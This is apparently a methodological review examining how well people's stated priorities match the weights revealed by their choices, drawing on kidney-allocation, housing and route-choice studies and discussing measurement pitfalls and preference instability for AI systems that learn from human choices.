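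The wording probably helped too, because participants judged how valuable it would be to move from the worst level of an attribute to the best, which kept them from having a different range in mind than the analyst. But they were reporting what they valued in a camera and weren't asked what had influenced their earlier choices. The results therefore show more about how to get useful weights from people than about how well people know their own decisions.

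### Which choices, and in which direction

People can correctly give different answers when asked about choices they just made and when asked about their views in general. Bilovich's participants chose among products from one category, such as milk, and then stated their priorities for two other categories. This kept the tasks from influencing each other and allows a fair comparison of group averages. But no participant reported on the choices they had just made, so a gap between the averages can't show that people misremember or misunderstand their own decisions.

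Ratings of how much an attribute influenced someone also don't show the direction of the influence. Morris and colleagues' scale ran from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices", so a person who wanted a large home could give the same answer as one who wanted a small one. The researchers therefore asked about direction separately. At first they showed the whole range of each attribute and asked which value people would like most and least, but participants found this confusing. In later studies they asked people to imagine two homes that differed only by one step on one attribute, and to say which they would prefer. Asking about each step can also reveal a preference that changes direction, such as the one for a mixed student body.

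Morris and colleagues asked separately which strategy people *should* use, so participants could state their ideals apart from their account of how they decided. The kidney survey by Keswani and colleagues had no separate question about ideals, though one of its closing questions asked how people had decided the difficult cases.

### When to ask

Researchers usually ask participants how they decided only after they have made their choices. If participants stated their priorities first, they might think harder than usual or choose in a way that matched what they had said. This risk may be small for ordinary purchases. In the laptop study, participants chose both before and after stating their weights, and Netzer and Srinivasan found no significant effect of the order. The risk may be greater for moral questions, because people are more likely to be working out their views as they answer.

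When people are asked how they decided only after they have finished choosing, their answers depend on memory. Participants in Morris and colleagues' study had just made 100 choices when they were asked. Participants in the kidney survey were asked after five sessions, and if someone had started out using six attributes and ended up using two, no single answer would have been correct for all their choices.

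Researchers also have to decide whether to tell people in advance that they will be asked how they chose. Morris and colleagues told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to report it. If participants had known, they might have adopted a rule that was easy to describe. Even so, being told to pay attention could have made them more observant than they are when they really look for a home, so they may describe unprompted choices less accurately.

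### Twenty interviews about kidneys

An interviewer can ask people for their reasons while they are still deciding. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024 for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, recruiting them through the research platform Prolific. The interviews are useful because people could answer at length, but the group leaned liberal and is too small to show how common any way of deciding is.

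The interviewers asked participants to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. Participants said which attributes should and should not count, and then thought aloud through three pairwise comparisons. In the first, the patients differed only on two attributes the participant had called relevant, and each attribute favoured a different patient. The other two comparisons were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study in which many people changed their answers when they saw the same patients again.

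Participants' reasons rarely resembled a weighted sum. One chose by life-years and considered dependents only if the years were close. Another considered a two-year difference in waiting time too small to matter, and treated one child and two children alike because the suffering would be enormous either way. A third counted three advantages for one patient against two for the other, but added that dependents and life-years mattered more. Half of the participants used a threshold or some other rule that a linear model can't represent.

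The interviewers then described five strategies:

- going with your gut
- choosing the option you would regret least
- choosing the option that gives you the most satisfaction or pride
- stringing together if-then statements about whether attributes cross certain cutoffs
- giving each attribute a priority weight and adding or comparing the weights

Participants rated how well each one fitted, from "not at all" to "perfectly". Most said the weights described them best, with the if-then statements second. But when interviewers asked about the weights, these participants could describe them only in relative terms. One said the transplant's chance of success counted more than obesity or waiting time, and that dependents counted less.

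This is weak evidence that people add up weights. The description, "add and/or compare", also fits the participant who looked at life-years first and dependents only if the years were close. None of the five options described relying on one attribute or counting advantages. The missing numbers are more informative. If the interviewers had insisted on 100 points, these participants would presumably have given figures that looked more precise than the knowledge behind them.

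In many cases, participants also confused their own strategy with the one they would recommend as a policy. Keswani and colleagues call this a limitation of the method, and their set-up encouraged it by having participants decide about patients while imagining that they were writing a hospital's rules. A participant's own decisions can depart from the policy they recommend, even within minutes. One participant said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but hesitated over them in the second comparison because they seemed to indicate quality of life. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds like this about whether an attribute was relevant.

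Keswani and colleagues concluded that the spoken reasons revealed more about how people decided than the strategy ratings did. The reasons are more detailed, but three choices per person are too few to estimate how much weight anyone gave each factor, so the interviews can't show whether those reasons were accurate.

### Attributes people say they ignored

People should find it easier to say which attributes they ignored than to give each one a weight. Economists call ignoring an attribute "attribute non-attendance". They worry about it because they often use choice experiments to estimate what people would pay for something, and a participant who ignores the price will appear willing to pay almost anything. *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) distinguishes between asking participants which attributes they ignored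 (stated non-attendance) and using a statistical model to look for signs of non-attendance in their choices (inferred non-attendance).

Hess and Hensher (2010), in *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, compared what people said with what they chose. They analysed the answers of 205 drivers in Sydney who had each chosen 16 times between their current route and two alternatives. Afterwards the drivers marked the attributes they had ignored in those choices. Hess and Hensher then estimated separate weights for the drivers who said they had ignored an attribute and for those who hadn't. The weights are negative because drivers dislike delays and costs:

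| Attribute | Said they ignored it | Average weight, others | Average weight, "ignored" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time in free-flowing traffic | 13% | −0.146 | −0.138 |
| Travel time in slow traffic | 16% | −0.168 | −0.098 |
| Running costs | 29% | −0.687 | −0.338 |
| Toll | 9% | −0.915 | −0.337 |
| Variability of travel time | 30% | −0.031 | −0.029 |

All five numbers in the last column differ significantly from zero, but they would be close to zero if the drivers had ignored these attributes. Drivers who said they had ignored the toll gave it over a third of the weight that the others did, and for two attributes there was no detectable difference between the groups.

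The reports are still informative, since the weights for slow traffic, running costs and tolls were clearly lower among drivers who said they had ignored those attributes. Some of these drivers may have ignored the attribute completely, while others only gave it less weight or skipped it in some choices. The question offered no way to say "I hardly considered it", so a driver who gave an attribute little weight had to choose between two inaccurate answers. Hess (2014), in *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, notes that statistical models can also fail to distinguish ignoring an attribute from caring little about it.

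Hindsley and colleagues surveyed 906 people about restoring Sarasota Bay in Florida and found that estimates of what people would pay depended on how the analysis accounted for ignored attributes. When they used people's own reports of what they had ignored, the estimates did not change. When they instead fitted a model with two groups, one that used every attribute and one that used none, the estimates fell by 15 to 20%, and the model put 24% of people in the second group. In a survey about charter fishing trips, the same kind of model put 45% in that group. But people who click at random also appear to use no attributes, so these percentages may include inattentive participants as well as people who chose to ignore attributes.

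People also ignore attributes for different reasons. In *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments*, some participants explained that an attribute made no difference to them. Hess describes another view, that overly complex surveys lead participants to skip some of the information. Two participants may therefore both tick "ignored", one out of indifference and the other out of fatigue, and a follow-up question asking why could distinguish the two cases.

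### Answers that look good

People may know what influenced them and prefer not to say it. Bilovich, drawing on work by Schwarz and Oyserman, divides answering a question into five steps: understanding the question, recalling the relevant information, inferring what is missing, fitting the answer to the scale, and editing it to make a good impression. If an answer is distorted only at the last step, the participant's self-knowledge may still be accurate.

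If people edit their accounts to look good, the gaps between accounts and choices should be largest for attributes that reflect well or badly on them. In another study, Bilovich sorted British shoppers into three groups by how often they said they bought ethical products. Stated priorities differed from choices in all three groups, but contrary to Bilovich's expectation, the ethical attributes did not account for the difference. Bilovich also describes a study by Mueller, Lockshin and Louviere in which wine buyers misreported the importance of packaging, an attribute with little moral significance. They rated it as relatively unimportant, but it had a much larger effect on their choices than their ratings suggested. A wish to look ethical is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap in shopping studies.

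Morris and colleagues, who studied choices of homes and films, warn that people may be unwilling to reveal social biases, or may be motivated not to notice them. This could matter more when people decide who gets a kidney. In the kidney interviews, almost everyone volunteered that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should be irrelevant. The patients' descriptions included none of these, so the choices could not show whether people acted on this view.

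Comparing people's accounts with their choices could miss the effect of wanting to look good, because people can adjust both. A participant who wants to seem fair can pick the patient a fair person would pick and then truthfully report having done so. His stated and revealed weights will match, but both may differ from the weights he would use if nobody were watching.

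## Measuring the gap between the two

If a participant scores life-years +3 and a model gives life-years a revealed weight of 46%, an analyst has to put the two numbers on the same scale before comparing them. Analysts usually do this by converting the participant's scores and the model's weights into shares, with each set adding up to 1.

### Putting accounts on the scale of revealed weights

Keswani and colleagues compared three kinds of account with the SHAP values. Participants scored how far an increase in each attribute had counted for or against choosing a patient, on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. The researchers removed the minus signs, rescaled the scores into shares, and compared these with each attribute's share of the SHAP values. They compared participants' rankings of the attributes with a ranking by SHAP value. For the written strategies, they coded each attribute as 1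 if the participant mentioned it and 0 if not, then rescaled these numbers into shares too.

For a participant with four attributes, the conversions might look like this:

| Account | Life-years | Dependents | Drinking | Waiting time | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | +3 | +2 | −1 | 0 | |
| Scores as shares | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 | Direction |
| Ranking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Intensity and ties |
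| Text: "mostly life-years and dependents" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | Direction, order and intensity |

A measure that ignores whether a factor counted for or against a patient can hide a serious error. If a participant says that being able to work counted in a patient's favour, but his choices favoured patients who couldn't work, the measure can still show perfect agreement between his account and his choices.

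Scoring a written account by the attributes it mentions can make a fuller account look less accurate. Suppose someone's revealed weights are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and she mentions all three attributes. Each attribute then gets a stated weight of 0.33, and the absolute differences from her revealed weights add up to 0.73. If she had mentioned only the first attribute, they would have added up to 0.60.

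Shares also depend on one another, because a person who gives more to one attribute has less left for the rest. Two sets of weights can therefore correlate for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. To reduce this dependence, Cash and Oppenheimer replace each share with its logarithm and subtract the average of the person's logarithms. Stated weights of 60%, 30% and 10% become 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. They replace shares of zero with 1%, because zero has no logarithm. The method makes small weights very influential, so mistaking 1% for 5% counts for more than mistaking 30% for 60%.

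### Five measures

Write $s_j$ for a person's stated share for attribute $j$ and $r_j$ for the revealed share. Researchers have compared them in five main ways:

| Measure | Calculation | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Summed absolute difference | $\sum_j \lvert s_j - r_j \rvert$ for one person | How far off the person's numbers are |
| Rank difference | The same sum, with ranks instead of shares | Whether the person knows the order of the attributes |
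| Within-person correlation | Correlation of $s$ with $r$ across one person's attributes | Whether the person gives more weight to the attributes that mattered more in his or her own choices |
| Across-person correlation | Correlation of $s$ with $r$ across people, for one attribute | Whether the people who say it mattered more are those whose choices show that it did |
| Share of choices decided differently | Answer every question once with $s$ and once with $r$, and count the disagreements | Whether the errors would change decisions |

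The summed absolute difference ranges from 0 to 2. Half of it is the share of weight the person put on the wrong attributes, so a difference of 0.80 means 40% of the weight is misplaced.

Rank differences are easier to interpret when people use all the attributes. A participant who used only three of eight attributes still has to rank the other five, and the model orders those five mostly by chance. If she ranks the top three correctly and the rest at random, her rank difference will average 8, compared with 21 for someone who ranks all eight at random. She appears to have made a fair number of errors, but they all come from attributes she didn't use.

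The differences also need to be absolute, because positive and negative differences between two rankings of the same attributes always cancel out, even if one ranking is the reverse of the other. *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* compared a ranking of sixteen attributes estimated by a regression on people's choices with the ranking people gave themselves, and reports that the average difference was not distinguishable from zero. Its more useful finding is that attributes ranked high by one method tended to rank high by the other, with substantial variation between people.

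The most practical measure is the share of choices for which the stated and revealed weights lead to different decisions, because two sets of weights can differ and still lead to the same decisions. Suppose a person states weights of 60, 30 and 10 points per level for three attributes but reveals weights of 50, 40 and 10. Option A is two levels better on the first attribute, option B is two levels better on the second, and they tie on the third. A wins by 60 points with the stated weights and by 20 with the revealed ones. If B is instead three levels better on the second attribute, A still wins by 30 with the stated weights, but B wins by 20 with the revealed ones. The share therefore depends on how many of the survey's questions have closely matched options.

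Analysts also need to avoid favouring the revealed weights by testing them on the same choices used to fit them. Cash and Oppenheimer had 239 people choose among homes in two sessions, a day or two apart. The revealed weights predicted 93% of choices from the same session but only 83% from the other session. The stated weights predicted 83% and 81%, respectively, so they predicted new choices almost as well as the revealed weights did.

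### Agreement within people and across people

The two correlations sound alike but can give opposite results. Imagine three people who divide 100 points among three attributes:

| | Stated weights | Revealed weights | Within-person correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 60, 30, 10 | 50, 40, 10 | 0.92 |
| David | 55, 35, 10 | 55, 35, 10 | 1.00 |
| Emma | 50, 40, 10 | 60, 30, 10 | 0.92 |

The within-person correlations average about 0.95, which looks like excellent self-knowledge. But Carla says the first attribute mattered more to her than it did to the others, when it mattered least to her, and Emma makes the opposite mistake. Across people, the correlation for the first attribute is −1. All three know the order that they have in common, and as a group they know nothing about how they differ. (The correlation for the second attribute is also −1, but this isn't further evidence. With the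 third weight fixed at 10, the second has to fall whenever the first rises.)

The across-person correlation can also be high when the within-person correlations are low. Suppose three people have revealed weights of (10, 50, 40), (20, 45, 35) and (30, 40, 30), and each overstates the first attribute by 40 points and understates the other two by 20. The across-person correlation is 1 for every attribute, because everyone misstates a given attribute by the same amount, which preserves the differences between people. But the within-person correlations average −0.67, because all three people wrongly rank the first attribute highest.

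Real data can show a similar split. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022) asked 86 people in Germany to predict their results on five Implicit Association Tests. These tests measure, for example, whether someone sorts words and faces faster when mathematics and men share a response key than when mathematics and women do. The participants were predicting reaction times rather than explaining choices, but the comparison has the same structure. The within-person correlation between predictions and results averaged 0.63, while the across-person correlation was only 0.24. For the across-person correlation to be high, participants have to know whether an association is stronger in their mind than in other people's, and they may have no way of finding out. The across-person correlation can therefore be low even when people know their own associations well.

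The across-person correlation is also a poor measure of accuracy for attributes that everyone weights similarly. If all participants give waiting time a weight of about 10%, both in their accounts and in their choices, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and the correlation will be low even though everyone's account is accurate.

Averaging over a group before comparing can hide individual errors completely. Carla, David and Emma have average stated weights of 55, 35 and 10, and their average revealed weights are the same. *Does technique matter* found a milder version of this effect when people stated their weights in several formats. Across formats, the group averages correlated at 0.71 to 0.97, but each person's own weights correlated at only 0.42 to 0.66.

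Within-person correlations also have weaknesses. Each is calculated from very few data points. With nine attributes, a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. For this reason, Morris and colleagues, who used nine, look at the whole distribution of correlations rather than at individuals. The choice of average can also matter. In the stereotype study, the mean was 0.63 but the median was 0.76, because a minority of participants had low or negative correlations.

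Morris and colleagues also keep the direction of each weight. This avoids the error about patients who can work, but it gives people credit for knowing the obvious. Suppose a renter's true weights are 0.8 for size, 0.2 for the kitchen, −0.8 for traffic and −0.2 for distance, and he reports 0.2, 0.8, −0.2 and −0.8. He has the importance of the attributes backwards, but the correlation between his true and reported weights is still 0.47, because he knows that he likes space and dislikes traffic.

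### Coarse scales and people who use few attributes

Seven-point scales cause a different problem. Suppose Ana and Ben each score eight attributes. Ana's choices depend on three of them, and mainly on one, while Ben's depend on all eight.

| Attribute | Ana: revealed | Ana: score | Ana: score as share | Ben: revealed | Ben: score | Ben: score as share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.19 |
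| 2 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 3 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.06 |

The differences add up to 0.80 for Ana and 0.10 for Ben. Neither put a less important attribute above a more important one. If we give tied attributes the average of the places they share, the rank differences are almost the same, 7 for Ana and 6 for Ben.

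The scale is the main cause of the gap. Its highest score is only three times its lowest score above zero, while Ana's first attribute mattered seven times as much as her third. Even the best answer available to her, such as 3, 1 and 0, would leave a difference of 0.20. Ana also made a mistake by giving one point each to two attributes that had no influence, but this explains only a small part of the gap. If she had given those two a zero, her difference would still be 0.65.

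Even that answer would be odd, because the scale runs to "strongly in favor of", and an attribute can strongly influence someone without being the one that matters most. Nobody told Ana that her scores should be proportional to her weights. So people who rely on few attributes will tend to look less accurate on this measure than people who spread their weight evenly. This could explain why score distances in the kidney study were largest among some of its most consistent participants.

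A correlation can give the opposite impression. Suppose someone decides by one attribute alone but scores it 3, two others 1 and the rest 0. The summed difference is again 0.80, but the within-person correlation is 0.90. Morris and colleagues recognised that people who decide by a single attribute can easily get a near-perfect correlation, and repeated their analysis without them. They also repeated it without the attributes that participants reported giving almost no weight, and with only each participant's three most heavily weighted attributes.

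### The noise ceiling

So far we have treated the revealed weights as exact, but in practice they are estimates, often from a dozen or so choices, so even a person with perfect self-knowledge would not match them perfectly. The noise ceiling is the level of agreement that such a person would reach.

One way to estimate it is to measure the same people twice. In Cash and Oppenheimer's two sessions on homes, the across-person correlation between one session and the next averaged 0.76 for stated weights and 0.47 for revealed weights. A standard formula says that two measures can't be expected to correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

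$$\sqrt{0.76 \times 0.47} \approx 0.60$$

By this reckoning, a correlation of 0.5 between accounts and choices would be close to the best possible.

That calculation counts everything that varies between sessions as noise, including people's own inconsistency. When the researchers simulated participants applying their first-session preferences faultlessly in the second session, the correlation for revealed weights rose from 0.47 to 0.75. Much of the instability therefore came from the participants rather than the method. Whether it belongs in the ceiling depends on what we want to know, because someone who wavers from day to day may still describe their average priorities correctly.

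The other way is to simulate people who know their weights perfectly, as Cash and Oppenheimer did:

1. Take one participant's stated weights and assume that they are true.
2. Create a simulated participant with these weights and give it the same kind of survey, with the same number of questions.
3. For each question, multiply each option's level on every attribute by the weight, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total.
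4. Fit the usual model to the simulated choices to get revealed weights.
5. Compare these with the weights from step 1, using the same measure as for the real participants.
6. Repeat for every participant and average the results.

The ceiling was a correlation of about 0.79 for school choices and 0.59 to 0.65 in four other domains, where the researchers used the logarithmic weights. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore fairly close to perfect knowledge in those four domains but well short of it for school choices.

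These simulations rest on the generous assumptions that participants never waver, never click carelessly and always add up weighted attributes. If real people do otherwise, they will fall short of the ceiling even when they know their weights. Researchers could make step 3 more realistic by adding random errors at the rate found in repeated questions, or by having some simulated participants use heuristics. For accounts on a coarse scale, they should also round the weights to the answers the scale allows. Ana's 0.80 would then be compared with 0.20 instead of zero.

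As John and Edwards had argued, a mismatch can come from an error in the model as well as in the person's account. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, illustrates this by using an equation as the judge, so that the judge's policy is known exactly. The equation used seven attributes to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place. When he analysed its predictions in the same way as the judgments of human participants, only five of the attributes were statistically significant. By the usual standard, an accurate report that the equation used seven attributes would count as an exaggeration.

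### The baseline

High agreement can be as misleading as low agreement. Most people who choose between kidney patients probably care about life-years, so a participant could describe their own choices quite well by giving the account most people would give. To estimate how much agreement arises this way, researchers can pair each participant's choices with another participant's account and measure the agreement again. They repeat this with many random pairings and use the average as a baseline.

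For Carla, David and Emma, comparing each person's revealed weights with the other two people's accounts gives an average within-person correlation of 0.99. This is higher than the original 0.95 for their own accounts, so the 0.95 is no evidence of self-knowledge.

Rahmani Azad and colleagues did this with 1,000 shuffles. Participants' own predictions correlated with their results at 0.63. Other people's predictions correlated with those results at 0.56 on average, and at no more than 0.62 in any shuffle. Much of the apparent self-knowledge was therefore knowledge of common stereotypes. But the difference of 0.07 understates what people knew about themselves, because the two sets of predictions overlap. When the researchers used both to predict the results, a participant's own prediction had nearly twice the weight of another person's (0.46 against 0.25).

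The across-person correlation doesn't need this correction, since shuffling the accounts brings it down to about zero. The other four measures do.

Once there is a ceiling and a baseline, the raw numbers become easier to interpret. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated both for choices of jobs, homes, romantic partners and colleges. For the baseline they simulated people who chose at random, and paired each of them with a real participant's stated weights:

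| Measure | Simulated perfect knowledge | Real participants | Simulated random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across-person correlation | 0.59–0.65 | 0.48–0.51 | About 0 |
| Distance between logarithmic weights | 0.27–0.33 | 0.31–0.37 | 0.42–0.46 |
| Choices decided differently | 6–7% | 14–17% | 66–67% |

The last row shows that about two-fifths of the disagreement among real participants would have appeared even if they had known their weights perfectly. The distances would be hard to interpret without the simulations, because perfect knowledge still gives a distance of about 0.3 and random choices give only about 0.44.

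Random choosers are an easy standard to beat, however. Real people share many priorities, so one participant's stated weights would probably predict another's choices much better than chance. Pairing each participant's account with another participant's choices would be a stricter test, particularly for the last two rows. An even stricter test, which Morris and colleagues used, is to ask someone who has watched a person choose to guess that person's weights. This is stricter because the observer knows what people generally want and has also seen what this person picked.

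## The kidney allocation study

Keswani and colleagues ran their kidney survey mainly to find out whether moral preferences are stable enough for an AI system to learn them from one round of questions. They compared people's accounts with their choices only in an appendix, and only for participants who had completed every session. That comparison sorts participants by how stable their choices were, so the results on stability have to come first.

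### The repeated patients

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed all the attention checks. Among these, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The main analysis covers the 404. Sessions took about 22 minutes each and were roughly two days apart, so the whole survey lasted a little over eight days.

Software chose most of the patients at random, but six comparisons appeared twice in every session, so anyone who finished the survey answered each of them ten times. The researchers shuffled the order of the attributes and swapped the patients' sides so that people would not recognise the repeated comparisons. They had picked the six from 17 candidates after a pilot with 67 people, to get a range from near-agreement to wide disagreement.

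In the two easiest comparisons, most attributes favour the same patient. For example, one patient would gain five more years of life, but the other is better on everything else. In the next two, each patient is better on two attributes and the two tie on the rest. The choice between a patient with no convictions and one with three children is one of these. In the two hardest, the patients differ on all eight attributes and the advantages are split about evenly.

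### How often people changed their answers

Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated comparison that match their more common answer. Someone who gives the kidney to A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8. The lowest possible value is 0.5, but a person who answered ten times by tossing a coin would average about 0.62, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

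On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when each patient had several advantages. An earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues, *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), had found similar results with fewer than 50 participants, who changed their answers to controversial kidney comparisons about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer over it. The larger survey confirmed both associations. It also had enough participants to sort into groups and to test in more detail how instability affects models trained on choices.

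People may be less consistent when they compare answers from an AI system. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is tiny, and participants could also answer "about the same", which gave them another way to be inconsistent. Most of the data that developers use can't show how consistent people are, because the same person rarely rates the same response twice (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). In one dataset that does contain repeated ratings, an annotator gave a response that merely echoed the prompt a score of 47 and then a score of 1.

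People can change their answers without changing their preferences. In the logistic model, a person with fixed weights still picks the less favoured patient 12% of the time when the log-odds are 2, and 38% of the time when they are 0.5. So even people whose priorities never changed would have switched more often on the hard comparisons, where the two patients' totals are close.

### Whether their priorities changed

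To look for changes in the weights, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each person's 60 answers from each session. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons and calculated

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $p_{\text{observed}}$ is the share of comparisons on which the two models agree and $p_{\text{chance}}$ is the share on which they would agree by luck. If they agree on 85% and would agree on 50% by luck, model stability is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

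Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so even someone whose priorities never changed would get somewhat different models from different sessions. This error should be no larger after a week than after two days, yet model stability fell as the gap between sessions grew. That decline is better evidence that some people's priorities changed than the disagreement alone, although the relationship is weak (a rank correlation of −0.12).

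The researchers then split the participants at the median on each kind of stability, which gave four groups. They counted an attribute as used if it had more than 10% of the person's total SHAP value:

| Group | People | Attributes used | Change over the sessions | Prediction error compared with the first group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | Fewest | More weight on the top attribute | |
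| Stable answers, unstable model | 49 | Fewest | More weight on the top attribute, less on the second | About 5 points higher |
| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | More | Little | About 5 points higher |
| Unstable answers, unstable model | 153 | Most | Weights shifted, but stayed spread out | 16 points higher |

(The 5 points are an average over the two middle groups, which did not differ significantly.)

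The researchers may have put some people in the wrong group. They scored each person by adding up model stability between consecutive sessions, but they don't explain how they treated missed sessions. A plain sum would have four terms for someone who completed five sessions but only two for someone who completed three, so people who left early would tend to be classed as unstable.

The number of attributes used is also less informative than it looks. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each person's weight was spread. Entropy is 0 if one attribute has all the weight and about 2.08 if all eight have equal shares. People with higher entropy gave less stable answers. In the researchers' regression, someone who divides the weight equally among six attributes would have a response stability about 0.13 lower than someone who divides it equally between two. They conclude that instability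 reflects how people deliberate and isn't just random noise.

But noise would produce the same pattern. If someone tossed a coin for every question, the true weights would all be zero, but the fitted weights would be small random numbers, and some would look substantial once converted to shares. On average, about four of the eight attributes would pass the 10% cutoff, and the entropy would be about 1.8, the same as for a person who gave six attributes equal weight. An inconsistent group will therefore appear to use many attributes whether or not its members do. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people in the last group may have answered more randomly, and found that they answered faster than the other group with unstable answers.

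They also report that this last group's weights kept moving away from their starting values, with a correlation of 0.74 between session and cumulative shift. This correlation is not very meaningful, because the shift is a running total of squared changes, which can never decrease.

### What instability does to prediction

To measure the errors in the table, the researchers trained a separate neural network for each person on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. They also trained the language model GPT-2 on half of everyone's pooled answers. In the published version, Keswani and colleagues report that GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group. Its error rates for the first and last groups differed by only 5 points, partly because it was also worse at predicting the steady people.

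Random choices can't be predicted, so any model will make some extra errors on people who contradict themselves, and these errors don't show that their preferences changed. The researchers therefore also trained networks on a single session and tested them on later ones. If people's priorities drift, the errors should grow with the time since the training session.

For the group with unstable answers and unstable models, errors grew significantly after three of the four possible training sessions, and the result for the fourth was borderline. The growth was modest. In the researchers' regression, a network trained on the first session starts with an error of about 24% for this group and 14% for the steadiest group. Each time the number of questions since training doubles, the error rises by about 0.8 points for the unstable group and 0.4 for the steadiest. Most of the difference between the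 groups is present from the start, so over a week or so, inconsistency seems to reduce accuracy more than drift does. The researchers expect larger changes over longer periods.

### What people reported at the end

Participants who completed all five sessions answered four closing questions. They described their strategy, explained how they had decided difficult cases, scored how much each of the eight attributes had influenced them, and ranked the attributes.

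The researchers measured separately how far each person's scores, rankings and written strategy were from his or her SHAP values. They then used the Kruskal–Wallis test to see whether each of these distances differed among the four groups. The test ranks all the distances from smallest to largest and checks whether some groups rank higher than chance would explain. A larger test statistic, H, means a larger difference between groups.

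| Account | H | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 7.69 | 0.05 |
| Rankings | 1.63 | 0.65 |
| Attributes mentioned in the written strategy | 4.11 | 0.25 |

To the researchers' surprise, the score distances were largest in the two groups with stable answers. (The sentence in their appendix stating this result is missing its adjective, but the explanation after it makes the direction clear.) They think this is probably because these people used very few attributes but still reported others as relevant. People with unstable answers used and reported many attributes, so their scores were closer to the SHAP values.

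### Whether the explanation holds up

The difference between the groups may be due to chance. With four groups, H has to exceed 7.81 to be significant at the 5% level, according to *Upper tail probabilities of chi-squared distributions*, and here it is 7.69. The p-value is about 0.053, which Keswani and colleagues round to 0.05 and call significant. They also ran three tests without correcting for multiple testing. If the groups didn't differ and the tests were independent, at least one test would give a result this strong about 15% of the time.

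If the 132 people who finished were split among the groups in the same proportions as the full 404, the two smaller groups also had only about 16 and 18 members.

Even if the difference is real, the coarse seven-point scale could have produced it without any difference in how well people knew their own weights. The rankings don't have this problem, and the groups hardly differed on them. This is consistent with the scale causing the difference, but it doesn't rule out the researchers' explanation, because everyone had to rank all eight attributes, including any they had ignored.

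The written strategies offer a better test, since people could mention as few attributes as they liked. If steady choosers tend to report attributes they didn't use, they should also do so in their own words. The difference between groups was not significant in the written strategies, although answering was optional and the test may have included even fewer people. It would be more direct to count the attributes that each person scored above or below zero and compare this with the number they used according to the model, but none of the three tests does this.

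Even such a count would depend on the 10% cutoff. A participant could have a revealed weight of 64% on life-years and 9% on each of four other attributes. Under the cutoff, only life-years would count as an attribute he used. If he correctly said that five attributes influenced him, he would seem to have overstated the number by four.

A participant's account could also describe the survey as a whole accurately but not its last session. People with stable answers put more weight on their top attribute as the survey went on, but they gave only one account, at the end. Suppose a participant's weights were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in the first session and 80%, 20%, 0% and 0% in the last, and averaged 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% overall. If the participant reported those averages exactly, the absolute differences between the reported weights and the last session's weights would still add up to 0.40. The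 researchers don't specify which sessions' SHAP values they compared with the accounts, so some of the apparent over-reporting may be accurate memory of how people started out.

The study has no noise ceiling for each group, which would help to separate these possibilities. Two sources of error could bias the comparison between groups in opposite directions. People who use few attributes tend to look less accurate than they are, but so do people who answer inconsistently, because their revealed weights are imprecise. In ratings of AI responses, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that weights fitted to individuals were barely reproducible from one part of a person's data to another, while the reasons people gave were far more reproducible. Simulating participants who know their weights perfectly, but who match each group in number of attributes and inconsistency, would show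 how much distance between stated and revealed weights to expect from these errors alone.

The distances also ignore direction, which was not always possible to express for obesity. Participants had to score the influence of an increase in each attribute, but the obesity scale ran from underweight to severely obese, so a participant who favoured patients of normal weight over both extremes could not describe this as being for or against an increase.

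On all three measures, people who chose consistently did not give clearly more accurate accounts than people who didn't. This hints that a settled policy may not be easier to describe, contrary to what one might assume. There was an early hint of this in Hoffman's work, where the less predictable of two judges described his weights better. The kidney data can't refute the assumption, because the groups were small and the comparison was subject to two opposing errors. The tests also don't show how accurate the accounts were overall, because they only compare the groups with one another.

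### Learning from choices alone

Keswani and colleagues conclude that even several sessions of choices don't show why a particular person changed. For example, people who kept contradicting themselves may not have formed a view yet, so a developer should ask them more questions before training on their answers. But they may instead believe that each patient deserves fresh and complicated thought. In that case, the researchers suggest following their current preferences and pointing out the inconsistencies to them.

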